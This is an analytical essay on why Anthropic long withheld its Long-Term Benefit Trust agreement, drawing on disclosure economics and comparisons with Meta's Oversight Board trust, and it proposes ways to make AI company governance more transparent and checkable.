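1. Outsiders can't judge the Trust without details such as the size of the supermajority that can override it, and Anthropic knows this.
2. If those details looked good, publishing them would cost Anthropic very little.
3. Anthropic has decided not to publish them.

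The conclusion is that the details probably look bad. The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which Stein-Perlman supported by pointing out how little Anthropic needed to publish. It could have replaced "supermajorities" with a percentage, or let an auditor read the agreement and publish an impression of it. Stein-Perlman objected only to the secrecy, not to stockholders having some power over the trustees.

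Some readers thought the post went too far. One commenter argued that a power with legal and political limits is still a power, and put the chance that a simple majority of stockholders could easily thwart the Trust at under 5%. Another thought readers should put the chance that the Trust is powerless at more than 10%. They disagreed partly about what "powerless" means.

A third commenter was pessimistic without guessing at Anthropic's motives or assuming it had something to hide. The commenter argued that few boards work well, so people should expect a new governance body to be mediocre until they see strong evidence otherwise, even if the company finds that evidence hard to provide.

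### How silence can unravel

Stein-Perlman's argument resembles a well-known result that economists call unravelling. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) showed that sellers who can prove their quality for free will end up revealing it, because buyers assume the worst of any seller who stays silent.

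Suppose ten companies have trusts whose strength ranges from 1 to 10, with one company at each level. Any of them can publish its trust agreement for free, and none can fake one. The audience assumes that each company that hasn't published has a trust of average strength for that group.

If nobody publishes, the audience gives every company the average score of 5.5. Company 10 can do better than that, so it publishes. The remaining nine average 5, so company 9 would lose four points by staying silent, and it publishes too. The average drops to 4.5 and company 8 follows. This continues until only companies 1 and 2 are left, with an average of 1.5, and company 2 publishes to get its full score of 2. The audience can then infer company 1's score even if it stays silent.

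If AI companies behaved like this, Stein-Perlman's conclusion would be almost certain. But real markets unravel only partly. Mathios (2000), in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, studied salad dressings before and after the United States made nutrition labels compulsory. Low-fat dressings already carried labels, while most of the fattiest ones didn't. The fattiest lost sales once they were labelled, so many shoppers hadn't realised that a missing label was a sign of high fat.

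### What stops the unravelling

Publishing may have a cost, and Verrecchia (1983), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, showed that even a small one lets some companies stay silent. Suppose each company that publishes loses two points to legal fees and awkward questions. Company 6 still publishes, because it ends up with 4, while the silent companies, including itself, would average only 3.5. Company 5 would end up with 3, the same as it gets by staying silent, so it has no reason to publish. If publishing took away five points, even company 10 would stay silent.

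The audience may also doubt whether a company has anything to publish, as Dye (1985) argued in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*. Suppose ten more companies haven't finished writing their trust agreements, and the audience can't tell which of the silent companies these are. If it expects the unfinished agreements to average 5.5, companies 1 to 4 can stay silent and be mistaken for companies that haven't finished.

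Anthropic's S-1 is a real example. Some people accused the company of deliberately leaving out its third-quarter results. Mowshowitz thought it much more likely that Anthropic couldn't prepare full statements to the required standard within 26 days, and expected the figures in the next amendment.

Finally, the audience may not notice the silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory game in which one player saw a secret number and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing, and another player guessed it. Players with low numbers often said nothing, and guesses about silent players' numbers were too high on average. If the audience in the example gives every silent company 5.5 no matter who else has published, companies 1 to 5 do better by staying silent.

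| What stops the unravelling | Who publishes | Who could publish but doesn't | Score the audience gives a silent company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 to 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Publishing costs two points | 6 to 10 | 1 to 5 | 3 |
| Ten other companies have nothing to publish | 5 to 10 | 1 to 4 | 4.6 |
| The audience ignores silence | 6 to 10 | 1 to 5 | 5.5 |

The same five companies stay silent if publishing would lose them two points or if the audience ignores silence, so an observer can't tell which is the case by counting silent companies. The two cases differ in how the audience treats those companies, so it matters whether investors, journalists and assessors marked Anthropic down.

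Publishing may also hurt the strongest companies most. Suppose each company that publishes loses half its score because investors dislike powerful trustees. Company 10 would end up with 5, less than the 5.5 it gets by staying silent, and the others would do even worse by publishing. No company publishes, so outsiders can't infer anything about a company's strength from its silence.

How strongly silence suggests weak terms depends on how often companies with good terms also stay silent. Suppose 100 companies have weak trusts and 100 have strong ones, and 95 of the weak group stay silent. If only 10 of the strong group do, about 90% of the silent companies have weak trusts. If 80 of the strong group do, the figure is 54%, hardly more than the starting 50%.

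American start-ups almost never publish the contracts that decide who controls them, which puts Anthropic closer to the 54% case. But Stein-Perlman was writing about how Anthropic had drawn attention to the Trust and asked for credit for it, and still didn't give the percentage after people asked, which is more suspicious than following ordinary practice. The percentages in the charter then turned out to be on file in Delaware, and Stein-Perlman tentatively found them reasonable, so at least one detail that Anthropic hadn't advertised was less damaging than its silence had made it seem.

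### Room to change the terms

A company that expects to revise a document may not want the public comparing drafts. Anthropic called its Long-Term Benefit Trust an "attempt to fine-tune our corporate governance" in its September 2023 announcement, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The company's governance changed a lot before the listing. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic was asking stockholders to approve a new structure that would give the co-founders control of most votes. Its sources were people familiar with the planning, not the company.

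A company can still amend a document after publishing it. Anthropic publishes its safety policy and has replaced it several times. If it had also published the Trust Agreement, it would have lost only the ability to change the agreement unnoticed. Stein-Perlman asked Anthropic to promise to announce any changes to the Trust, which would have barely constrained the company if it expected to make none. Anthropic's 2023 descriptions of the Trust did not include that promise.

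The wish to keep options open could explain the conduct of some other developers at least as well. xAI dropped its benefit status without announcing it, and Google DeepMind replaced the names of its safety councils with a phrase general enough to fit almost any committee. Neither company has said that this was its reason.

Unwritten promises are even easier to change. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, claims that Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave early investors and staff the impression that the company wouldn't push forward the frontier of AI capabilities. According to the post, Anthropic later released models that it said did push the frontier, without clearly acknowledging a change of policy. If this account is right, the people who relied on that impression had no written commitment to hold the company to.

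KSL reported that Anthropic cited flexibility as its reason for planning for a future without the Trust's special stock. Those plans are now public, so Anthropic evidently thinks its rules can be flexible without being secret.

### Investors and safety advocates

Anthropic needed money from investors who might worry that the Trust was too strong, but it also wanted to reassure people who might worry that the Trust was too weak. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post suggested that the company was managing its reputation with investors. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, investors might have seen strong trustees as a source of similar chaos. This explanation would reverse Stein-Perlman's conclusion, because Anthropic would have been hiding good terms.

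The crisis at OpenAI can't explain why Anthropic first withheld the percentage. Anthropic left it out of its announcement in September 2023, and its lawyers also left it out in October, but OpenAI's board didn't dismiss Altman until November 17. The crisis might help explain why Anthropic stayed silent afterwards.

Stein-Perlman also replied that Anthropic sometimes boasted of the Trust's independence. Dario Amodei had said that every traditional investor looked at the Trust and that some were alarmed that "this body of random people" could act against stockholders' interests. A company trying to keep investors calm probably wouldn't repeat that in public. Anyone investing billions of dollars can also ask to read the contract first, and the commenter who proposed the theory expected Anthropic's major investors to know the details anyway.

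A more modest version of this explanation withstands these objections. In 2023 Anthropic emphasised the trustees' independence, while Morley and colleagues described the stockholders' override as a "failsafe" that protected investors. A specific percentage would have made it harder to reassure both groups. If Anthropic had written "51%", safety advocates would have thought investors could easily overrule the trustees, and if it had written "95%", some investors would have worried that they could never remove bad trustees. Without a figure, each group could imagine one it liked. No public document shows that Anthropic chose its wording for this reason, and a company can also leave out a number just to keep an announcement short.

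### Lawsuits

A published promise can be used as evidence in court. Customers or investors might claim they relied on it, and a regulator might call it deceptive if the company acted differently. This gives lawyers a reason to prefer "we may consult" to "we will obtain consent". OpenAI's decision to leave some governance details out of the safety framework it published for California is consistent with this concern.

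Concern about liability explains why companies make vague promises better than it explains why they keep a contract secret. Stein-Perlman pointed out that the Trust Agreement, unlike some of Anthropic's policies, is a legal document that sets out what people can do to one another. It bound them whether or not it was public. Publishing it might still have been somewhat risky, because critics could have looked for differences between the agreement and Anthropic's descriptions of it.

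One commenter said they had asked people at Anthropic many times to clarify its commitments. All of them said they couldn't and referred the commenter to the company's official publications. The commenter described this as a general policy against giving answers that could be mistaken for official statements. Such a policy would reduce the legal risk from careless remarks, but it would also mean that nobody at the company will explain an official publication that is vague.

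When Anthropic decided to go public, omitting governance terms became a greater legal risk than disclosing them. A private company risks little by leaving a term out of a blog post, but investors can sue a listed company if its registration statement omits something important. Anthropic describes its structure as "novel" on the cover of the S-1, and an unusual structure is hard to summarise without misleading someone, so attaching the full agreement was safer. Liability can explain why Anthropic didn't publish the terms in 2023 and why it did in 2026, although the company hasn't given it as a reason for either decision.

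### Confidentiality, privacy and unfinished work

Investors often ask start-ups to keep their contracts confidential, which may be why Anthropic never published its Voting Agreement. That explanation is weaker for the Trust Agreement, because the charter, which anyone could buy from Delaware, already contained detailed voting thresholds for changing the Trust's powers. Anthropic and its investors can't have considered such numbers very sensitive.

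Anthropic says the redactions in its commercial contracts are for confidentiality, which is plausible because suppliers and rivals would like to know the prices and revenue targets. Google and DeepMind may have had a similar reason to keep the agreement behind DeepMind's ethics board private, since it was part of a takeover. But that wouldn't explain why they refused for years to name the board's members.

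Privacy is an even weaker explanation at Anthropic, which has named and publicised all its trustees. Its announcement about Ben Bernanke covers his years at the Federal Reserve and Princeton, and Christopher Stubbs mentioned being a grandfather in a statement that Kahn quoted. Anthropic could have blacked out any home addresses or security arrangements in the agreement, and the percentage of stockholders needed to override the trustees doesn't identify anyone.

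A related worry is that publishing the thresholds would help a hostile investor work out how many shares to buy. One commenter guessed that Anthropic had this danger in mind when it required stockholders to hold their shares for a minimum period before they could enforce the Trust. But withholding the thresholds may not stop such an investor, who would have enough money to buy a copy of the charter.

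Anthropic may have left its arrangements vague because they weren't finished. In September 2023 it wrote that it had been developing the Trust since the company was founded. By May 2024, though, the agreement was complete enough for the trustees to have used their powers to appoint a director. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, told Stein-Perlman in 2024 that he expected the company to publish more about its governance. This suggests that he saw no permanent obstacle to doing so, but he gave no reason for the delay.

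This explanation works better for the months before the listing, when Anthropic was rewriting its charter and adding new classes of stock. An agreement published in August might have been out of date by November. loops wanted the Trust Agreement published at once but conceded that a delay of a month or two was "not that bad". Securities law also limits publicity by companies preparing to sell stock, and Anthropic's notice about its confidential draft cites a rule that restricts what such notices can contain. Its silence from June 2026 onwards is therefore weaker evidence about its motives than its silence over the previous three years.

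### The missing penalty

No law required Anthropic to publish the Trust Agreement while the company was private, and few people with influence over the company seem to have minded that it didn't. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, according to Kahn, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave it their highest governance grade that summer. Assessors generally gave companies little credit for publishing such details.

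Vague descriptions may even have improved the Trust's reputation. Stein-Perlman noticed in 2024 that a journalist writing about Anthropic had wrongly said that power "ultimately lies with a small, unaccountable group", overlooking the stockholders who could override that group. The journalist resembles the audience in the ten-company example that ignores silence. With that audience, a company with a below-average trust does best by publishing nothing.

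Some readers were less generous and assumed something close to the worst. The Effective Altruism Forum post called Anthropic's board and Trust weak, influenced by investors and opaque. The headline of Gioino's *Harvard Law* (2026), a Fortune article from June 2026, described a safety mission that "Wall Street can veto". But unravelling requires an audience that can penalize a company for staying silent, and a forum post or a critical headline does almost no harm to a company that raises tens of billions of dollars.

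OpenAI, which hasn't published the contract on its safety committee's powers, and Safe Superintelligence, which hasn't published its investors' rights, face no penalty either.

The lack of a penalty only partly explains why companies stay silent. If publishing had no downside, a company with good terms would have no reason to withhold them, so something must make publishing slightly unattractive. A cautious lawyer would be enough, or a manager who expects every answer to bring more questions. Because such a small deterrent would do, this explanation is hard to refute, which is a weakness. But it does imply that companies will publish when silence starts to harm them, and rarely much earlier.

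### Pressures towards openness

Recruiting should put pressure on Anthropic in particular, because many people who work there care about AI safety and could easily find jobs elsewhere. Candidates may have asked about the Trust in private and received good answers. But Anthropic kept growing while the agreement was secret, and there is no public sign that it lost enough recruits over the issue to reconsider.

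Customers have put even less pressure on the company. The exhibits Rijo reviewed include images for case studies of Walmart, PayPal and Verizon, all of which used Anthropic's products before the agreement was public. A company choosing an AI model has urgent questions about price, reliability and the security of its data. It also has little reason to study the trustees' powers in advance, because it can switch to a rival if Anthropic's governance fails.

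Public criticism may have had a small effect. Some time after Stein-Perlman's post, Anthropic began listing its directors and trustees on a main page of its website, which people could expect it to keep up to date. One commenter was about 75% confident that criticism had also influenced when Anthropic announced that Jay Kreps was joining the board. Stein-Perlman thought coincidence or questions inside the company were more likely explanations. Anthropic had little to lose by releasing names and dates, and it kept the contracts private.

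Companies have published binding terms mainly when a public authority could delay something they wanted. OpenAI couldn't reorganise without satisfying two attorneys general, who then published their conditions. Anthropic couldn't sell stock to the public without filing a registration statement. The AI laws in California and New York give those states less of this power over governance, because a developer can comply by describing its safety procedures without explaining who controls its board.

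### What Anthropic's publication shows

Anthropic could have published the Trust Agreement at any time after September 2023. It published it on October 26, 2026, and announced the price range for its offering 15 days later, on November 10. Companies usually announce a price range as they begin presenting an offering to investors, and the SEC requires them to publish the registration statement at least 15 days before those presentations begin. So Anthropic seems to have published the agreement about as late as its timetable allowed.

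Anthropic had already sounded out investors by then. Bilanz reported on October 22 that executives had recently met public-market investors and emphasised the company's fast-growing revenue and technology, while the Trust's terms were still undisclosed. The timing is consistent with Anthropic publishing only when it has to, but it is equally consistent with the liability explanation or with Anthropic still finishing the documents.

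Anthropic filed the agreement as Exhibit 99.1, which suggests it may have had some choice about including the full text. The SEC's rules use 99 for additional exhibits that a company wishes to file, while required documents such as charters and important contracts have lower numbers. If Anthropic did have a choice, it deserves a little more credit for openness. But SEC staff may have asked for the agreement when they reviewed the draft, or Anthropic's lawyers may have feared that a summary alone would mislead investors.

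The founders and employees together can overrule the trustees, according to Mowshowitz. Some critics had expected Wall Street to hold that veto.

In 2024, a commenter on the LessWrong copy of Stein-Perlman's post thought that Anthropic's board probably had far less real power than its employees and leaders. Another commenter disagreed, arguing that Amazon and Google wouldn't have invested billions of dollars unless they had more power than the staff or the Trust. The formal terms now look closer to the first commenter's view, but they don't settle who has practical influence, since a supplier can pressure a company without a vote.

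None of this shows whether the original terms were embarrassing. Anthropic reorganised its stock for the listing and probably revised the Trust Agreement too, so the 2026 text is poor evidence of what stockholders could do in 2024. If the old agreement set thresholds as low as the old charter's, readers who took "supermajorities" to mean something like 80% would have had reason to feel misled. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing the earlier versions of the agreement.

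Investors bought the stock above the announced price range even though they could read the Trust's terms. If Anthropic had kept those terms private for fear of scaring investors away, the fear was exaggerated, at least by 2026. It might have been more justified in 2023, when the company was much smaller and needed each investor more.

### Motives that remain after a listing

Anthropic can no longer gain anything by hiding the text of the Trust Agreement, but it still has commercial reasons to be vague about other things. It will continue to keep revenue targets and prices out of its filings, even where they affect how expensive a safety decision would be, because rivals will want those figures for as long as the contracts last.

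Companies probably fear lawsuits more once they are listed, which gives their lawyers more reason to favour broad warnings and cautious descriptions. Companies could also choose such wording because they need to please both investors and safety advocates. SEC rules also stop a listed company's senior managers from giving important information to selected investors before the public has it, so staff have another reason not to answer individual questions about governance.

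Anthropic will find it harder to change its rules unnoticed, because it must report amendments to its charter and bylaws within days. It can still change its practices without telling anyone. The trustees could stop asking for certain information, or managers could start sending them less, without amending any document. There is still no penalty for silence about how the trustees use their powers.

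All of these motives remain as strong as before at companies that haven't listed. OpenAI has submitted a draft registration statement, and if it follows Anthropic's example, it will publish the contract on its safety committee about 15 days before it starts presenting its offering to investors. Thinking Machines Lab and Safe Superintelligence have announced no plans to list, so they have no deadline for disclosure.

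## Would publishing the documents be enough?

If AI companies published all their governing documents, outsiders could answer most of the eight questions about who controls them. They still couldn't tell whether trustees and directors would use their powers, or be sure that the companies had left nothing out. Meta's Oversight Board is a useful precedent because its trust agreement and some evidence of how Meta treats the board are public.

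### Four levels of openness

A company can publish its governing documents and promise to announce changes promptly. It can also publish how people have used their powers, including votes and reasons, and let an independent party check confidential material.

| Level | Which of the eight facts it supplies | What outsiders still have to worry about |
|---|---|---|
| Governing text | 1 to 7, if the company publishes every contract as well as the charter | The text may be out of date |
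| Notice of changes | 8, if notices cover appointments; keeps 1 to 7 current | Practice can change while the text stays the same |
| Use of powers | Nothing new about the rules, but shows how 2, 6 and 7 work in practice | Insiders choose what to report |
| Independent check | Any fact that remains private, at least in summary | The checker may be careless or too friendly |

The text of a document can settle some questions, such as who can enforce Anthropic's Trust. In 2024 Stein-Perlman worried about an undefined group of stockholders who could "enforce" it, and Sharma found the rule in the filed Trust Agreement. To sue, outside stockholders need at least 10% of the relevant votes, not counting those of the Trust and the founders' Class F share. They must have held that much for a year and must keep it until the lawsuit ends. Amazon and Google hold about 28% of Anthropic's stock, all of it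 non-voting. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, a tenth of the remaining stock would be worth about $108 billion. The voting trustees, the company and Founder LLC can also enforce the agreement, so in practice insiders will probably decide whether anyone takes a trustee to court.

The Trust Agreement doesn't contain every rule about the trustees. Under Anthropic's safety policy, the chief executive and another senior officer normally decide whether a risk assessment is good enough to proceed. But Sharma points out that if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its systems add little to the risks other developers already create, both the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the assessment. This gives the trustees a narrow right of consent. Anthropic has rewritten the policy several times, so outsiders would need notice of changes to know whether the trustees still had that right.

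OpenAI's published terms may change too. The corporate governance scholar Fried told Fortune that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to go public at a reasonable valuation, the company might ask the attorneys general to modify their 2025 agreement. If they agreed, people who had read only the original would be wrong about the Foundation's powers.

Outsiders also need a way to find out about documents they have never heard of. Quillon, the invented company, could publish its charter and trust agreement in full and still mislead outsiders, because the founder's control comes from a separate voting agreement. An independent checker could ask the trust, the founder and the investors to confirm in writing that no other contract affects their votes.

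### The Oversight Board's trust agreement

The Oversight Board's outside experts review Meta's decisions about posts. A Delaware purpose trust, the legal form Anthropic also uses, pays for their work and is responsible for protecting their independence. The Oversight Board Trust's *Deed of Amendment* (2023) includes the whole agreement, which Meta and the trustees have amended four times since October 2019.

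| Subject | General rule | Meta's power |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing trustees | Three to eleven individuals, plus a trust company | Appoints them and names the chair, who breaks ties |
| Length of service | Two years, then renewable terms of three years | Can direct a trustee to resign around the end of a term, without giving a reason |
| Removal during a term | The trust company can remove a trustee if the other individual trustees consent | Can remove a trustee after a formal complaint to law enforcement alleging serious misconduct |
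| Amending the agreement | The individual trustees and the trust company must agree | Must also consent |
| Further funding | The trust company can recommend it | Can refuse |
| Information | Trustees have no general duty to inform outsiders | Gets monthly accounts and anything it decides it needs to meet regulations |

Meta has more control over who serves as a trustee than Anthropic's managers do, because Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors. Meta's agreement sets trustees' pay at $200,000 a year, or $220,000 for the chair, adjusted for inflation. Meta can end a trustee's service when a term expires, so these figures show readers roughly how much pay a trustee might lose by displeasing the company.

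Meta gave up some important powers. It can't revoke the trust or take its money back, though it can exchange the trust's assets for others of equal value. The trustees decide whether to end a Board member's contract.

Even this detailed agreement is vague in places. Meta and any other contributors "hereby commit that they and their respective platforms intend to follow" the Board's decisions on individual posts, which is weaker than committing to follow them. The agreement also mentions an "enforcer", but its main text doesn't name one.

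The 2023 amendment is public too, but readers have to find the previous version to learn what changed. The amendment replaces the trust's statement of purpose without marking the differences, and it replaces one definition with the words "Intentionally Omitted". A promise to give notice of changes would be more useful if the notice had to include a marked-up copy.

### Meta's influence in practice

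According to the Oversight Board, Meta gave the trust $130 million in 2019 and later agreed to contribute another $150 million. Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026) reports that in 2024 Meta committed at least $30 million a year for three years. The trust agreement doesn't require Meta to keep contributing, so anyone who read it could see that the Board depended on Meta's goodwill.

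They couldn't see how Meta would use that dependence. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported in 2026 that Meta had cut the Board's funding significantly, planned further cuts, and might stop paying after 2028. Its unnamed sources also said that Meta was referring cases to the Board more slowly. That could make the Board less influential without any change to the trust agreement.

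In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* (May 2026), the Board's co-chair Carozza announced a "top-up" to secure its operations through 2028 but didn't give the amount. It was $13 million, according to heise online's *Meta's Oversight Board receives another 13 million US dollars*, which credits Reuters among others with making the figure public. The top-up is less than half of what Meta had promised for a single year in 2024.

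The agreement helps explain Meta's bargaining position. Platformer reported that one option was for the trust to break with Meta and create a new organisation to do similar work for other platforms. The trust's stated purpose allows work for other platforms, but the trustees need Meta's consent to form a new company or move the money to another trust. Meta could therefore block at least some versions of this plan.

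Outsiders also can't tell from the agreement whether Meta has ever pushed out a trustee. At the end of a term, Meta directs the trustee to resign, so an announcement that someone had "resigned" could mean that they chose to leave or that Meta told them to. Announcing changes would help only if the announcement included the reason.

The Board's own work is better evidence of its independence. It issued more than 300 policy recommendations between 2020 and 2025, and Meta implemented about 75% of them, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*. The percentage doesn't show whether Meta implemented the difficult recommendations or only the easy ones. MediaPost also noted that the Board had recently criticised Meta's approach to moderation and fact-checking. In October, the co-chairs issued a statement on election integrity in response to Meta's handling of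 the "No Kings" Instagram account (Oversight Board, 2026). The Board was evidently willing to challenge Meta in public while relying on its money.

### Proposals for AI companies

In 2024 Stein-Perlman asked Anthropic to publish the Trust Agreement and to promise prompt notice of major changes. If Anthropic wouldn't publish it, Stein-Perlman suggested letting a trusted outsider read the agreement in confidence and say publicly whether they had big concerns.

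Anthropic has since published the agreement, but a trusted reader could still help with documents that remain private, such as OpenAI's contract on its safety committee's powers. The public would learn little if the reader reported only "no big concerns", because readers differ in what concerns them. It would be better to give the reader a fixed list of questions, such as the eight facts, and let them publish the answers without the company's approval. For OpenAI, the reader might confirm, without quoting the contract, that the committee must approve every major model.

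In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) ask developers to disclose details of their governance structure, as companies in other industries must do in annual reports. They argue that without this disclosure, the public and regulators can't judge whether a company manages risk adequately. They also recommend independent audits, because risk procedures that nobody checks can become "purely performative". But the proposal doesn't list the documents a developer should publish, so a company might claim to satisfy it with a chart of committees. The researchers thank Stein-Perlman for comments, so the two proposals aren't fully independent.

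The AI laws that New York and Illinois adopted in 2026 don't require developers to publish trust agreements or voting contracts. Fisch's older proposal would confine governance terms to the charter and bylaws. That would make more of a private company's governance public, because anyone can buy a copy of its charter.

Investors can also ask for changes. SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, urged Anthropic to delay its listing over safety concerns, according to *SOC Investment Group urges Anthropic to delay $2 trillion IPO*. On November 10, 2026, the group published a letter urging caution about the offering. Anthropic went ahead nine days later.

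Sharma's proposals concern boards directly and have three parts:

- **Authority:** The company specifies who can pause a release, what evidence triggers a pause, what must change before work restarts, and who can override it. Anyone who overrides a pause must record the reasons before the release.
- **Money:** The finance chief works out what a 90-day delay would cost before the board approves a launch, including computing bills, obligations to customers and effects on pay.
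- **Consequences:** If managers bypass a safeguard, the matter goes promptly to a board committee, with a plan to correct the problem and clear penalties.

Sharma also advises companies that buy AI to negotiate for notice when promised protections change materially. These proposals would create records that a checker could examine. If a company had never calculated the cost of a delay, or had no record of who approved an override, the checker could report that without revealing any commercial figures.

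### Objections to more openness

Trustees may speak less frankly if they expect the public to read what they say. They might keep half-formed worries to themselves or settle difficult questions by phone before a meeting. But outsiders rarely need a full transcript. The US Federal Reserve publishes minutes of its interest-rate meetings after three weeks and transcripts after about five years. Ben Bernanke, now one of Anthropic's trustees, chaired the Fed under that system. An AI company's trust could publish its decisions, vote counts and brief reasons soon after a meeting and keep the discussion private for longer.

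Publicity could also endanger trustees, since someone might threaten one who had blocked a popular model or allowed a feared one. This is a reason not to publish how each person voted. A tally without names would give some protection, though a unanimous vote would still reveal everyone's position. The danger to trustees is a poor reason to withhold the rules, however. The Oversight Board Trust's deed names six trustees and gives their pay, and the trust can black out parts of its published accounts to protect Board members' privacy.

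Protecting commercial secrets is a better reason to withhold records of decisions than to withhold a trust agreement. If trustees objected to an unreleased model, the record might show rivals what the model could do. The trust could publish its reasons after the release, or leave out the technical details. If a delayed account would still be dangerous, for example because it described a security weakness, an independent reader could confirm that the trustees had received the information and voted.

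Boilerplate is harder to prevent. Quillon's trustees could report every year that they had "engaged constructively with management on safety", which would be true of almost any trust. Lawyers like such sentences because they are hard to prove wrong. Trustees would find it harder to be vague if they reported how often they met, which requests for information the company refused, how long each seat stood empty, and how many proposals they rejected. Numbers can mislead too, as the Oversight Board's 75% could, so a short account of the year's most serious disagreement might be more useful than another statistic.

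### Will the overseers act?

Even complete documents describe only what overseers are allowed to do. Kingston, a business ethics professor, used public announcements in 2026 to judge how much influence Anthropic's Trust actually had. Kingston answered "Kinda" when asked whether the Trust had elected a majority of the board as promised.

Publishing a record of decisions would help, but a record with no objections is hard to interpret. Suppose careful trustees would object to one release in ten, while passive trustees would never object. If an outsider starts out thinking the two types are equally likely, three releases without an objection lower the chance that the trustees are careful only from 50% to 42%. Ten such releases lower it to 26%, which is still far from conclusive. The lack of objections would be even weaker evidence of passivity if managers dropped risky plans because they expected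 the trustees to object.

In this example, a single objection would prove that the trustees weren't passive. Real trustees could object to something trivial for show, so it matters how much an objection costs the company. If trustees delayed a profitable model for two months and managers accepted the delay, outsiders would learn much more than from ten complaints about the wording of a policy. Zico Kolter's testimony that OpenAI's safety committee had twice formally asked for delays is evidence of this kind, though it would be stronger if the public knew which models these were and what the delays cost.

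Overseers also need to be able to enforce their decisions, which OpenAI's directors couldn't do when they dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. Sharma's 90-day costing could show in advance whether a company could afford to obey its overseers. A checker could also interview trustees and safety staff without managers present, and ask whether anyone had discouraged them from objecting.

Listed companies must disclose when a director resigns over a disagreement. An AI company could voluntarily apply the same rule to its trustees. Outsiders would then learn more from an announcement that a trustee had left, because they could expect to hear about any dispute behind the departure.
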